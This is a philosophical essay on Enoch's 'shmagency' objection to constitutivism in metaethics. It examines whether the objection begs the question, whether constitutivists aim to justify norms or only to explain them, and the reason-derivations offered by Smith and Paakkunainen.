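An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that an opponent has no reason to accept unless they already accept the conclusion. Suppose two collectors disagree about whether Vermeer painted a certain picture, and one argues that he must have because the signature is his. This premise begs the question if she believes it only because she already thinks the picture is a Vermeer, but not if she has compared the signature with others that both collectors accept as genuine.

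So a true premise can beg the question, and a premise that begs the question against one opponent may be good against another. An argument is not flawed just because its premises lead to its conclusion, since that is true of every valid argument.

Enoch concludes only that constitutivism is not the whole account of normativity, so he could beg the question against constitutivists without relying on realism, by assuming that authority must come from somewhere other than agency. A philosopher who traces all reasons to desires might find that assumption obvious, but a constitutivist would have no reason to accept it.

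The disputed premise is that the standards of an enterprise give a person reasons only if she has a reason to engage in it. Enoch applies this premise to agency, and what he is asking constitutivists to accept depends on how much theory he builds into the word "reason".

### If the reason must be independent of agency

On the realist reading, a reason to be an agent is an irreducibly normative fact that counts in favour of being an agent, whatever agency is like and whatever anyone wants. The premise then implies that, unless such a fact exists, the standards of agency give the woman who promised to help her friend no reason to get up.

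Constitutivists deny this from the start. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* (Clark 2014) traces Velleman's denial to a principle he takes from Bernard Williams: a consideration is a reason for someone only if it engages a motive she has or could reach by sound deliberation. If this principle is true, nobody has reasons that hold regardless of their motives.

Williams concluded that reasons are subjective. But he also observed that a demand might be objective without being part of the fabric of the world, if anyone had to accept it to be a rational agent. Velleman looks for this kind of objectivity. He thinks all agents share the motive of self-understanding, so reasons that rested only on that motive would hold for every agent.

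Williams may be wrong that an agent's reasons depend on the agent's motives, and a robust realist has to think that he is. But asking Velleman for a reason that holds whatever anyone's motives are does not show that Williams is wrong, so on the realist reading the objection begs the question.

The objection still shows that a constitutivist who accepted the demand and looked for an independent reason to be an agent would have given up on explaining all of normativity. It may also help a realist explain why constitutivism does not convince her. Neither result gives a constitutivist any reason to change her mind. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* adds that simply asserting that there is a non-constitutivist reason to be an agent would also beg the question, at least against constitutivists who hope to account for every reason. Paakkunainen notes there that Enoch's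 objection does not include that assertion.

A realist could fall back on the general doubt that non-normative facts could explain normative ones, but that doubt needs its own argument. According to Silverstein, Enoch acknowledged in 2011 that constitutivists might be able to explain what it is for something to be a reason without citing a further norm.

### If agency may supply the reason

On the constitutivist reading, a person has a reason to be an agent if agency's own standards favour being one. Whether they do depends on the theory. Velleman's answer is favourable, since he thinks the aim of self-understanding supports its own pursuit. Smith's answer is mixed. According to Paakkunainen, Smith thinks the moral desires of an agent in perfect working order might sometimes call for her to give up her life for others, in which case she should not remain an agent.

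Neither answer harms constitutivism. Enoch claims that the standards of agency cannot supply a reason to be an agent, and on this reading constitutivists can reject the claim. But a favourable answer doesn't help them much because, as Paakkunainen points out, a reason that came from agency would be one of the reasons constitutivists have to explain. Someone who doubts that agency's standards give the woman a reason to keep her promise will also doubt that they give her a reason to be an agent. So Enoch can show that Velleman's answer is no evidence for constitutivism, but not that constitutivism is false.

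### Choosing and "shmoosing"

Velleman can be read as arguing that Enoch's demand for an independent reason is unintelligible as well as unfair. Leffler is not sure that Velleman endorses this argument, and Paakkunainen presents it as one way of reading him. She takes it seriously because it would be both a positive case for constitutivism and a reply to Enoch.

The argument begins with incomplete questions. "How does one win?" has no answer until somebody names a game. If the game is chess, the rules of chess determine which answers are correct. Velleman's own example is the question whether a telephone is correct rather than a tree, which nobody could answer without knowing the standard of correctness.

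On this interpretation, "Why be an agent?" is incomplete in the same way. It may mean "Why choose to be an agent?", in which case the standards of agency determine the answer, because choosing is something agents do. Or it may mean "Why shmoose to be an agent?", where shmoosing is whatever shmagents do in place of choosing. In a passage that Silverstein quotes, Velleman asks whether the speaker is trying to make "an autonomish shmoice". If so, the answer depends on whatever standards shmagency has, if any. On this argument, nobody can ask for a reason to choose agency and expect the answer to come from outside agency.

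Velleman's general theory helps explain why he thinks choosing brings its own standard. On Clark's account, the theory starts with belief. To believe something is to represent it as true in an attempt to get the truth right, and a reason for belief indicates what would make that attempt succeed. A man's gold band is a reason to think he is married because it indicates that this belief would be true.

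Velleman treats action in the same way. A bereaved woman who shakes uncontrollably is not acting, in his sense, but one who indulges in a good cry is, because she fits her behaviour to an idea of what she is doing. She is trying to behave in a way that makes sense, and a reason for action indicates what would make that attempt succeed. If he is right, anyone who asks for a reason to do something is already asking how well it meets the aim of action.

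Enoch replies that non-constitutivist reasons seem intelligible, and Leffler agrees. "Should I be an agent?" isn't incomplete in the way that "Is a tree taller?" is. This is evidence against a claim about what the question means, but it doesn't show that there are any non-constitutivist reasons. People could understand "What is the largest prime number?" before anyone proved that there isn't one. Similarly, the demand for an independent reason to be an agent might make sense even if no such reason were possible.

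Paakkunainen's criticism is more damaging. She agrees that anyone who asks for a reason should say what it would be a reason for, since reasons for belief are different from reasons for action. But it doesn't follow that we can answer a request for a reason to act only by appealing to the standards of agency. Constitutivists and their critics disagree about this further claim, so she concludes that Velleman is the one who begs the question.

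Paakkunainen's example is a chess player who has made a bet and will probably lose her home unless she loses the game. If the player asks how to win, only the rules of chess matter. If she asks which move to make, her home matters much more. She still needs the rules, because she has to know which moves are bad in order to play them, but the standards of chess do not settle her question, even though it is about chess moves. Velleman would have to show that questions about what to choose are like the question of how to win rather than the question of which move to make. Paakkunainen finds no argument for this in his work.

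A defender of Velleman could answer that the player's home matters to her as an agent. Chess is only one of the things she does, so a consideration from elsewhere in her life can outweigh it, whereas nothing she does lies outside agency. This is a fair reply, since the example doesn't prove that any reasons come from outside agency. But it relies on a difference between agency and chess, as Ferrero's closure argument does, rather than on the meaning of "why", so an analysis of the question alone doesn't show that reasons from outside agency are impossible.

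### If "reason" carries no theory

On the neutral reading, a reason to be an agent is a consideration that counts in favour of being one, whatever makes it count. Constitutivists can hardly object to this use of "reason", since they need it to say what their theory explains.

Enoch can now support the disputed premise with cases that constitutivists can accept, such as the chess player in the collapsing building and the game of stealing food from children. They would probably say the same of practices that are not games, such as duelling. The code of duelling laid down how a gentleman should respond to an insult, but it did not by itself give him a reason to shoot anybody. People can make these judgements without any theory of reasons, so generalising from them gives constitutivists a reason to accept Enoch's premise.

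A generalisation from games may not extend to agency. People invented chess and duelling, and could have invented them differently, but Paakkunainen notes that it is controversial whether agency is a social construct. A child who noticed that somebody had written the rules of every game in the house would have only weak evidence that somebody had also written the rules of arithmetic, because arithmetic differs from games in a way that affects the conclusion. Constitutivists think agency also differs from games in such a way. Enoch can point to the player who is unable to stop, but that case removes only the difference that people can usually quit a game, and leaves the others.

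Enoch's claim that the standards of agency cannot supply a reason to be an agent also depends on the likeness between agency and games. If that likeness is only probable, so is his conclusion. On the neutral reading, then, Enoch does not assume realism. He has some evidence that constitutivism leaves something out, but he has not proved it.

### O'Hagan's charge

Enoch's position would be stronger if only a reason to be an agent could give agency's standards their authority. But in a sentence from *Shmagents, Realism and Constitutivism About Rational Norms* that Paakkunainen quotes, O'Hagan (2014) says it would be question-begging to suppose that constitutivists must appeal to "a regress-stopping reason to be an agent" to show that the aims of agency are not arbitrary. She denies that the shmagency challenge is a coherent objection and thinks that a questionable foundationalism lies behind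 it. She also rejects Enoch's positive case for realism.

Foundationalists hold that justification must end in something that supports everything else and needs no support itself, but their opponents deny this. In a crossword, for example, an answer gains support from the answers that cross it, even if the solver was not certain of any of them at first. If the aims of agency could gain support in a similar way, constitutivists could show that those aims are not arbitrary without finding a single reason that supports everything else. The charge against Enoch is that he has no right to rule this out in advance, though the charge doesn't establish that constitutivists can do it.

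The charge that demanding a reason assumes realism is fair against anyone who accepts only a reason as an answer. Enoch could reply that constitutivists raised the regress themselves. Silverstein, for instance, recommends the view partly because norms that came from agency would not depend on further norms, and it is reasonable to ask whether a theory does what its defenders claim. But constitutivists proposed to stop the regress with a fact about what agency is, not another reason. So Enoch can ask whether that fact stops the regress, but this does not entitle him to demand a reason. To justify that demand, he has to return to the analogy with games.

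According to Leffler, O'Hagan defends constitutivism by arguing that a shmagent would have to deny a minimal norm of responsiveness to reasons. Leffler replies that this norm does not give constitutivists enough to explain normatively forceful reasons.

### Critics who do not assume realism

Philosophers who reject realism can also press the objection, so it does not depend on realism. For example, a philosopher who traces all reasons to desires might say that the woman has a reason to be an agent only if being one serves some desire of hers. But this premise begs the question as badly as the realist's does, because constitutivists do not accept the desire-based theory either. To avoid begging the question, a critic has to start from something that constitutivists already have reason to believe.

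Tiffany comes close to doing this when he charges constitutivists with equivocating between thin and thick agency. Anyone can object to equivocation, whatever they think reasons are. Leffler reports that Tiffany also allows that constitutivism may be true of some extremely weak norms. Enoch does not allow this, since on his argument even the weakest norm of agency would have no authority without a reason to be an agent. Tiffany is therefore not relying on Enoch's realism, but he does assume, as Leffler complains, that someone could be an agent in the thin sense only.

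Leffler tries to avoid the same mistake. In his argument from the Martians, he grants Korsgaard her account of agency and describes reasons neutrally. Realists and desire theorists could both accept, for example, that reasons depend somehow on natural facts, such as whether an experience is painful. He also leaves readers free to add their own theory of where a reason's force comes from.

Leffler relies on the principle that if the Martians' reasons look just like human reasons, the same theory should explain both. This principle doesn't assume realism. A desire theorist could accept it and apply it to the Martians, because they act on ordinary beliefs and desires. Leffler also calls it hasty to conclude that constitutivism fails, since some version of it may be able to deal with his examples.

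The weak point in Leffler's argument is still his stipulation that beings without Korsgaard's feature, such as his Martians, could seem to have reasons. Silverstein compares a being that lacks such a feature but is otherwise just like an agent to "shmess", a game just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. Leffler can answer that the Martians' psychology is hardly unusual, since many philosophers think that human action comes from beliefs and desires in the same way.

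The disagreement is now about what it takes to act rather than about realism. Tiffany and Leffler show that a critic can raise a version of the objection without being a realist, but each relies on a claim about agency that some constitutivists reject. Enoch cannot easily use these claims, because he offered to grant constitutivists whatever account of agency they liked.

Clark shows that a critic can also grant Velleman his theory of reasons and still ask whether it supports the idea that all agents share one motive. Anyone searching for her keys must want to find the keys, and anyone searching for a dog must want to find the dog, but there need not be anything that all searchers want to find. Similarly, every action might aim at making sense as the particular action it is, without all agents sharing a single aim. Clark says that this is not Enoch's worry. The objection begs no question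 about reasons, but it is a problem for Velleman in particular, not for constitutivists in general.

### The burden of proof

Paakkunainen reads Enoch as in effect conceding, in *Shmagency Revisited*, that he has given no positive reason to think agency must be like other enterprises. That affects who bears the burden of proof.

Someone bears the burden of proof for a claim if nobody has to accept it until they have argued for it. Enoch bears the burden for his claim that constitutivism must fail, and if Paakkunainen reads him correctly, he has not met it. The subtitle of his 2006 paper, *Why Normativity Won't Come from What Is Constitutive of Action*, claims more than he has shown. Constitutivists bear the burden for their claim that the standards of agency give people reasons. The concession reduces Enoch's objection from a refutation to a request for an explanation.

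Paakkunainen thinks this gives constitutivists no extra work, because anyone who says that reasons come from agency already has to explain how. She also does not think the games make this task harder by showing that constitutive standards need some addition. Constitutivists may not have to add anything, provided they can explain what connects reasons for action with agency in particular.

Ferrero thinks more of the burden now falls on the critics, who must find an actual inconsistency in the norms of agency. Enoch's concession does not support this, because he admitted only that he has not shown agency to be like a game. Constitutivists cannot treat that admission as proof that agency is unlike a game.

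Paakkunainen is right that constitutivists have long needed to explain why the standards of agency give people reasons, but the games limit which explanations they can give. If an explanation works just as well when "agency" is replaced with "the game of stealing food from children", it fails, because it implies that the player has a reason to take the sandwich. For example, a constitutivist might tell the woman in bed that breaking her promise would be a bad exercise of agency. This explanation fails because someone could equally tell the player that leaving the sandwich alone would be a bad move. Ferrero's closure argument passes the test, because nothing similar is true of the game, but it doesn't explain why the woman has a reason to keep her promise.

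## Which constitutivists aim to justify norms and which only to explain them

Suppose the woman who promised to help her friend wants to know why she has a reason to go. Her sister, who teaches philosophy, is quite sure that she should get out of bed, but wants to know what makes promises binding at all. A constitutivist has a justificatory ambition if they try to give the woman a reason to accept that her promise binds her, and an explanatory ambition if they try to tell the sister what makes it binding, whether or not the answer moves the woman.

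An argument for the woman must start from things she already accepts, and it fails if she can follow every step and still reasonably wonder whether she must go. An explanation for the sister can assume that promises bind people. It fails if it is false or leaves out part of what makes promises binding, but not just because the woman stays in bed.

The sister wants to know what makes it true that promises bind people, not how people came to believe it. So if a constitutivist gives her a correct explanation, the woman has a reason to go, even if she hears the explanation and rejects it.

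### What the objection threatens

Enoch's objection applies most directly to constitutivists who aim to justify norms. Suppose one of them tells the woman that breaking her promise would be a bad exercise of agency, and she asks why she should be an agent. He may be able to reply by showing that her question is confused, but if he has no answer she could accept, he has failed to justify the norm to her.

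The sister could overhear all this and learn nothing about what makes promises binding, since people often reject correct explanations. A critic needs a further premise to turn the woman's unanswered question into an objection to the explanation. Enoch's claim that an enterprise's standards give reasons only to people who have a reason to engage in it would be enough. If that claim is true of agency, the explanation is incomplete, whoever is asking.

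Explaining norms also cannot be separated from justifying them if a norm binds people only when no well-informed, clear-thinking person could plausibly doubt it. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, this idea was in the background in 2006, because Enoch's main targets, Connie Rosati and Korsgaard, each held a version of it.

Paakkunainen sees no reason why constitutivists in general should accept this, since their arguments are intricate and well-informed philosophers still disagree about most theories. She adds that a good enough explanation might quiet most doubts anyway. Merely saying that certain standards are constitutive of agency is far from fully explaining how they give people reasons, so a doubter unmoved by that claim might still find the full explanation persuasive.

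### Korsgaard's test of reflection

Korsgaard puts justifying moral norms ahead of explaining them. In her 1992 lectures, she observes that even people convinced that an action's rightness is reason enough to do it may ask for "an account of rightness that this conviction will survive". An account passes this test if a person who fully understood where morality's claims came from could still endorse them. Mandeville's account, on which scheming politicians invented morality, fails. A successful account need not show that morality is good for the person, although Korsgaard allows that this might be one answer.

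In the 1996 book, Korsgaard makes the test part of her account of what a reason is. Baiasu reconstructs the argument in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy* (2016). Human beings can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, and to have a reason is to bring this questioning to a successful end. They do this by relying on a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves. The woman in bed may conclude that she must go because she is a loyal friend.

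She can question that identity too, since people do drop their friends. But if she dropped every such identity, she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs some practical identity simply because she is human, a reflective animal that cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts must value her own humanity, and that valuing it brings moral commitments. Korsgaard addresses this conclusion directly to the sceptic: "you must take something to be normative".

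If Enoch's question "Why be a rational agent?" makes sense, this argument faces a serious problem. Korsgaard seems to think the questioning has to stop at one's identity as a rational agent, because it makes no sense to doubt whether that identity gives reasons. Paakkunainen points out that Enoch's question is a problem for this view, but not for the general project of explaining reasons in terms of agency.

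Baiasu finds other gaps. The argument concerns what people are committed to if they act, but a sceptic may deny that anyone has to act in Korsgaard's demanding sense. The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics described a life in which people follow appearances and custom without committing themselves to any belief. And if every action requires the same commitment, wrong actions require it too, so the commitment alone does not determine whether the woman should get up.

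*Constructivism in Metaethics* surveys other critics, who reject the step from needing humanity to valuing it. They argue that a condition of value need not be valuable, just as a baker needs an oven to make anything edible but need not think the oven is edible. Korsgaard replies that the difficulty disappears if some principles are constitutive of rational activity. But her case then depends on the authority of those principles, which Enoch questions.

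### Aims that people cannot shed

Velleman wants both to explain norms and to justify them. In 2004 he wrote, in a remark Silverstein quotes in *Inescapability and Normativity* (2012), that the point of looking for an aim common to all action is to find "a nonnormative foundation for our norms of practical reasoning", which would explain those norms. In 2009 he also offered a justification, claiming that practical thoughts can be "objectively valid by being inescapable". So he can tell the woman that her question is part of an attempt to make sense of what she does, though he cannot promise her that the attempt will favour morality.

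Katsafanas is more openly concerned with the doubter. His 2013 book begins with the problem of justifying morality's authority against scepticism. He argues that all action has two aims. One of them, which he takes from Nietzsche and calls the will to power, is to meet and overcome resistance. He thinks any aim gives a person some reason to pursue it, so these aims would give everyone reasons. He tells the person who asks "Why be an agent?" that she has no alternative.

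Ferrero objected in 2018 that she does have alternatives, though terrible ones. She could end her life, or perhaps have an operation that destroyed her capacity to act. People rightly ignore such options when deciding what to do about a stubborn habit, but they can hardly ignore them when deciding whether to be an agent at all.

Katsafanas responds to the worry that people might be stuck with the aims of agency, as an addict is stuck with a craving, by saying that they cannot help approving of the will to power. But if an unavoidable motive has authority only when people approve of it, it is hard to see why unavoidable approval should have authority by itself. Ferrero suspects that the question about the aims would come up again about the approval.

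### Silverstein's missing step

A commitment that nobody can give up may still be mistaken. Silverstein makes this point against both Korsgaard and Velleman. Korsgaard writes, "We find ourselves to be valuable. Therefore, of course, we are valuable." Silverstein denies that this follows. If people could not help believing that the stars influence their lives, this would not be evidence for astrology. If anything, it would suggest that they all shared a delusion. Similarly, everyone might be unable to stop pursuing something they ought not to pursue.

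Silverstein thinks constitutivists can supply the missing step, but only by using a separate metaethical theory about what normative judgements are. One candidate is expressivism, the view that these judgements primarily express practical attitudes, such as plans or desires, rather than beliefs about how the world is. For an expressivist, the woman who asks whether her humanity is really valuable is asking whether to value it. She can settle this only by deliberating, and if Korsgaard is right about which commitments people cannot escape, she will decide to value it.

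On this version of the view, nobody infers that humanity is valuable from the fact that people cannot help valuing it. As she deliberates, the woman thinks about the value of humanity, not her own psychology. The fact that she cannot escape her commitment only allows an onlooker, such as her sister, to predict how the deliberation will end.

Expressivism and the appeal to inescapability address different doubts. Expressivists can answer Mackie's worry about strange normative entities by denying that normative judgements aim to describe any. Silverstein notes that the appeal to inescapability adds nothing to this reply. The appeal helps someone who accepts that some commitments are right but worries that hers are wrong.

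Expressivism may not suit Velleman, though, because he thinks people can be driven towards something without valuing it. The woman's drive for self-understanding might therefore influence all her deliberation without leading her to conclude that self-understanding is worth having. Silverstein's other candidate is a reductive theory, which identifies normative facts with facts of some other kind. In *Ethics and Practical Reasoning*, he defends a related idea, that ethical reasoning is reasoning about sound practical reasoning. A constitutivist who accepted this could try to use the nature of agency to say which practical reasoning is sound.

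If Silverstein is right, Korsgaard and Velleman have to take sides in the usual metaethical disputes, which both hoped to avoid. Korsgaard called her view a "genuine alternative" to the standard theories. A constitutivist who relies on expressivism needs an argument for it, and she cannot expect a robust realist to grant it, because the two views conflict.

### Raising the price

Michael Bratman claims less for the norms he studies than Korsgaard and Katsafanas claim for theirs, but he may have more to say to an ordinary doubter. He studies planning agency, the capacity to settle in advance what one will do. This capacity comes with norms, such as that a person's plans should be consistent. For example, someone who plans to carry boxes at nine should not also plan to sleep until noon.

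Bratman grants that planning norms have authority only for people who have a reason to govern themselves, and he does not try to derive that reason from the nature of planning. He also does not claim that all agents are planners. He therefore accepts about planning what Enoch says about agency in general, and is not a constitutivist about the ultimate source of the norms' authority.

He can still tell a sceptic what she would lose by rejecting the norms. The capacity to plan also supports long projects, self-government and much of what people do together. The woman might think she would lose little by ignoring one plan for one morning, but if she rejected the norms of planning altogether, she could not expect to keep a career or organise a house move with a friend. Only a sceptic prepared to give up all of this could reject the norms consistently. Peter Railton had made a similar reply to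 sceptics in 1997.

The loss matters only to someone with a reason to want what she would lose. Almost everyone thinks they have such a reason, which is why the reply works so well in practice, but Bratman leaves it to others to explain where that reason comes from. The reply also doesn't settle whether the woman should keep her promise, because she could make her plans consistent by cancelling the house move.

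### Defence and explanation

In 2018 Ferrero claimed only to have disarmed the external question. He admits that earlier defences of constitutivism, including his own, may be incomplete because an agent can still ask the internal question. He also considers the possibility that the norms of agency never forbid anyone to stop being an agent, and thinks they could still have authority over everyone who remains one. He therefore doesn't promise the woman a reason to remain an agent, and she may be subject to the norms without one.

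In his 2015 paper, Smith responds to doubts about whether reasons can come from agency by trying to derive reasons from agency. Paakkunainen argues that explaining reasons in terms of agency could succeed even if nobody had any reason to be an agent. Neither philosopher thinks that such an explanation has to convince a shmagent.

Smith also criticises Korsgaard, but for her starting point rather than for trying to answer the sceptic. According to Baiasu, Smith accuses her of "a grave mistake" in tracing reasons to an identity that people have necessarily, because human beings are also necessarily biological creatures, and the demands of reproduction might conflict with their reasons to help other people and not interfere with them. Baiasu replies that Korsgaard starts from people's capacity to question all such demands, so this capacity itself imposes none of them.

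| Author | Ambition | Reply to "Why be an agent?" |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard (1996) | To justify | You already value your humanity if you act for reasons. |
| Velleman (2009) | To explain and to justify | If you are choosing, you are already trying to make sense of what you do. |
| Katsafanas (2013) | To justify | You cannot avoid acting, or help approving of its aims. |
| Bratman | To show what else depends on the norms of planning | If you stopped planning, you would lose much else that you care about. |
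| Silverstein (2012) | To justify, with a metaethical theory to complete the explanation | Deliberate, and your inescapable commitments will lead you to an answer. |
| Ferrero (2018) | To defend constitutivism against one challenge | Only an agent can ask, and she must use the norms of agency to answer. |
| Smith (2015) | To explain | It depends, and sometimes you should not. |
| Paakkunainen (2018) | To explain | There may be no reason, but you can have other reasons without it. |

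### Whether anyone retreated

A critic may suspect that constitutivists turned to explaining norms only after Enoch showed in 2006 that they could not answer the skeptic. If so, they should have made stronger claims before then than afterwards.

Korsgaard does not fit this pattern. She set out to justify morality's claims in 1992 and seems to have kept that aim. *Constructivism in Metaethics* lists her, citing work from 1983 to 2019, among the philosophers who treat Kantian constitutivism as a response to scepticism about practical reason. Katsafanas does not fit it either. Seven years after Enoch's paper, he made one of the boldest promises to answer the sceptic. Velleman described his explanatory aim two years before Enoch's paper appeared, and his later appeal to inescapability, if anything, made his claims more ambitious.

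The charge is a little fairer when made against Ferrero. By 2018 he was relying on closure alone and was more explicit about what this left open, while keeping his conclusion. But he had already distinguished the external question from the internal one in 2009, and had not claimed that blocking the first would answer the second.

Bratman, Silverstein and Paakkunainen never made such a promise. Bratman's claims about planning were conditional from the start, and Silverstein's 2012 paper criticises other philosophers for thinking inescapability was enough. Paakkunainen calls her positive proposal a sketch and does not claim to have shown that constitutivism is true.

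Smith is harder to place. The "holy grail" he described in 2013 sounds like an answer to the immoralist, but the conclusion he hoped to reach was only about people who use their capacity to respond rationally. It could be true even if many others found the argument unconvincing. His 2015 derivation is consistent with that aim.

Constitutivism as a whole has changed more than these individuals have. In 1978 Alan Gewirth promised to derive a substantial moral principle logically from the nature of human action. Silverstein explains that such a derivation would answer general doubts about ethics, because its premises would not be ethical ones. *Constructivism in Metaethics* reports that recent constructivists increasingly treat constitutivism as only part of an account of moral norms. This change can reasonably be called a retreat, although different people made the two claims.

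### What the doubter loses

One of constitutivism's main advantages was supposed to be that it could answer the doubter. Korsgaard complained that realism "refuses to answer the normative question". If constitutivists now say they owe the doubter no argument, a realist may reasonably ask what they still object to in realism.

How much they have given up depends on who the doubter is. A shmagent who is indifferent to reasons would be difficult for anyone to convince. But Onora O'Neill argues that even a sincere inquirer cannot have a non-circular defence of the most basic standards of reasoning, because the defence must use either those standards, which is circular, or others, which would not vindicate standards that are supposed to be fundamental. If she is right, constitutivists lose little by admitting that they cannot offer such a defence, but they can no longer criticise realists for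 failing to offer one.

The woman in bed is a different sort of doubter. Like the person in Korsgaard's lectures, she already accepts that she has an obligation, and she wants an account of it that she can believe while still thinking she should go. An explanation might be enough for her, since she doesn't need an argument that would defeat every sceptic.

Some constitutivist explanations may fail this milder test. Suppose a follower of Velleman tells her that she has a reason to go because going would make more sense to her as a loyal friend. She might object that this explanation is about her picture of herself, when her friend had seemed to be what mattered. Learning the explanation could weaken her commitment, much as learning Mandeville's would.

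A constitutivist who aims only to explain norms could reply that a true explanation may be disappointing, and that the woman's reaction is no evidence against it. This position is consistent, and the sister may be satisfied with it. But a philosopher who takes it has given up answering the normative question as Korsgaard understood it, and must argue for constitutivism over realism on other grounds, such as that it does without irreducible normative facts.

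## Whether reasons can be explained without a reason to be an agent

Suppose someone asks what makes a promise a reason to do what one promised, and a constitutivist answers that it comes from the nature of agency. Enoch would say that this explanation is incomplete without a reason to be an agent. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen argues that the explanation doesn't need one, and sketches how it might go. Smith has worked out a fuller explanation.

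### Red things and reasons

Paakkunainen first supposes that there is a reason to be an agent. If that reason is independent of agency, constitutivism doesn't explain all reasons. If it comes from agency, it is itself one of the reasons to be explained. It doesn't help constitutivists in either case, and she finds it hard to see how they could be worse off without such a reason.

Enoch could accept the first half of this argument, since he also thinks that a reason to be an agent would not save constitutivism. So the argument depends on showing that the standards of agency could give people reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

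Paakkunainen supports this with an analogy. A hundred objects are red because of how their surfaces reflect light, perhaps together with facts about typical viewers. Those facts need not be red, and no further red object need explain why the hundred are red, since they might be the only red things in the world. Similarly, objects may be spherical because of how their particles are arranged, even if nothing else is spherical. In general, things can have a property without getting it from something else that has it, and Paakkunainen sees no grounds for treating the property of being a reason differently. The woman's promise could be a reason for her to go because of facts about the standards of agency, even if she had no further reason to obey those standards.

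Paakkunainen allows that some properties may be exceptions, and challenges her critics to explain why being a reason is one of them. Legal validity might look like an exception. A parking by-law is valid because a valid statute lets the council make it, but this chain of laws cannot go on forever. On H. L. A. Hart's account, it ends with a basic rule that exists because officials accept it, not because a further law authorises it.

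Some reasons also depend on others. Smith quotes Derek Parfit's remark that every instrumental reason gets its force from some other reason. The friend has a reason to hire a van, for example, because she has a reason to move house. Parfit thought that any such chain must begin with a fact that gives someone a reason to want something for its own sake. Reasons to make good chess moves seem to be dependent, which would explain why they require a reason to play. A constitutivist can accept this and say that the reasons that come from agency begin the chain.

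The analogy is therefore a reply to anyone who thinks that only a reason could make something a reason. It is a weaker reply to Enoch, who relied on examples of standards that give no reasons by themselves. Someone could agree that tomatoes are red because of something that isn't red, and still doubt that they are red because of their weight. Paakkunainen says that her argument does not show that agency's standards give people reasons. To show that, constitutivists need to explain what connects those standards to reasons.

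### Smith's three links

In 2015 Smith published *The Magic of Constitutivism*, which describes constitutivists as united by the conviction that they can derive an account of reasons from abstract premises about action and agency. As Paakkunainen sets out Smith's own derivation, it has three links, and Smith takes each to be analytic, or true because of what the words mean:

1. An agent has a reason to act in a certain way just in case doing so brings about an outcome that is desirable relative to her.
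2. An outcome is desirable relative to her just in case her ideal counterpart desires it.
3. Her ideal counterpart is the version of her that functions optimally as an agent.

So the woman has a reason to get up if and only if getting up brings about something she would desire if she functioned as well as an agent can.

The first link connects reasons with outcomes. Smith could count the woman's keeping her word as part of the outcome, and so answer the objection that a promise gives her a reason to keep it whatever the results. The words "relative to her" allow different people to have reasons to bring about different things.

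The second link connects desirability with what the woman's counterpart would want, rather than with what the woman happens to want this morning. In his 2013 paper, Smith describes the counterpart as the agent herself in the nearest possible world where she has the relevant capacities to the highest degree and uses them. Perhaps the woman wants to sleep only because she thinks five other people are coming to help. Her counterpart knows that four have cancelled, and may want something else.

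The third link is Smith's claim that agents belong to a "goodness-fixing kind", Judith Jarvis Thomson's term for a kind that has constitutive standards, as houses do and pebbles do not. Agents act by combining beliefs with final desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, so a good agent knows the world and realises her final desires in it.

These links do not yet produce any moral reasons. Smith imagines a man who wants only to have fun and doesn't mind if that involves torturing a baby. If being ideal meant only knowing more and being better at getting what one wants, the man's ideal counterpart might still want to have fun this way, and the man would then have a reason to torture the baby. David Hume's account of desire allows this because it places no limits on what a perfectly rational person may want for its own sake.

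Smith replies that the two capacities of Hume's ideal agent, to realise desires and to know the world, conflict. Suppose a novelist wants, for its own sake, to believe that his book is good. To be ideal at realising his desires, he must believe this whether or not it is true, but to be ideal at knowing the world, he must believe it only if it is true. A follower of Hume could accept the conflict and assess agents separately on each capacity. But Smith thinks that a more coherent mind is a better one, and that an ideal agent would therefore also desire not to interfere with her own ability to know things, strongly enough to override the novelist's wish. He can think of no other psychological state that would remove the conflict equally well.

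Smith then extends the desire to the agent's future. An agent who wanted to deceive herself tomorrow would be no more ideal than one who wanted to deceive herself now, so ideal agents also protect their future abilities, including the ability to realise their desires. Smith argues that it would be arbitrary to limit this concern to oneself, because an agent directly controls only her present thoughts and desires and affects her future ones from outside, much as she affects other people's. He concludes that all ideal agents want to help others have these abilities and to avoid interfering with their use.

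Smith uses this to explain promises. His example is a young man who arranges to meet a friend at the cinema and then doesn't feel like going. The young man has led her to believe something false, and to act on a desire she has no chance of realising when she could have acted on another. The woman in bed would do much the same to her friend, who may have turned down other offers of help. According to Smith, the woman's ideal counterpart would want her not to do this, so she has a reason to go.

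The derivation also explains Smith's view that people should sometimes give up being agents. For example, an engineer on a flooding ship might be able to save thirty passengers only by closing a watertight door from the flooding side, where she will drown. Her ideal counterpart wants to protect the passengers' capacities, and may well want the door closed. If so, the engineer should close it, and the standards of agency explain why she should stop being an agent. Smith accepts this consequence of his theory and doesn't regard it as an objection.

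But the engineer probably has some reason to remain an agent. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, notes that the capacities an agent's ideal counterpart wants to help include the agent's own. So the case shows only that the engineer can have reasons from agency even when, on balance, she should stop being an agent. Paakkunainen's claim is stronger, because it also covers a world in which nobody has any reason to be an agent.

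### Two kinds of ideal agent

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, objected that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In Smith's earlier work, what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational, meaning in the best position to judge what is desirable. In his later work, the ideal agent is an excellent member of the kind *agent*. If the two senses differ, showing what an excellent agent would want does not show what anyone has reason to do.

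Lindeman replies that the two ideal agents need not have all the same desires. Smith needs the fully rational person to share only the desires that make someone excellent as an agent. A fully rational person must be well informed, because someone who judged correctly in ignorance would merely be lucky. Lindeman argues that a person with no desire to protect her own thinking would also be lucky to judge correctly, because she might damage her ability to form true beliefs whenever doing so helped her get what she wanted.

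This reply works well for the desire to protect one's own thinking, but it doesn't by itself show that a fully rational person would want to protect anyone else's. Bukoski also attacks Smith's steps to that conclusion, including the assumption that an ideal agent has what it takes to remain ideal, as far as she can control it. Bukoski points out that good things of other kinds don't always preserve themselves. For example, a good missile destroys itself when it hits its target.

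Lindeman answers with Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that can be completed and activities that cannot. Someone telling a joke finishes when she reaches the punchline, but nobody finishes spending time with friends, although people do stop. A missile's guidance system has to last only until the missile arrives. The things people want for their own sake, such as looking after their families or being good neighbours, are never complete, so the capacities that serve them are always needed. This explains, without assuming anything about morality, why agents differ from missiles.

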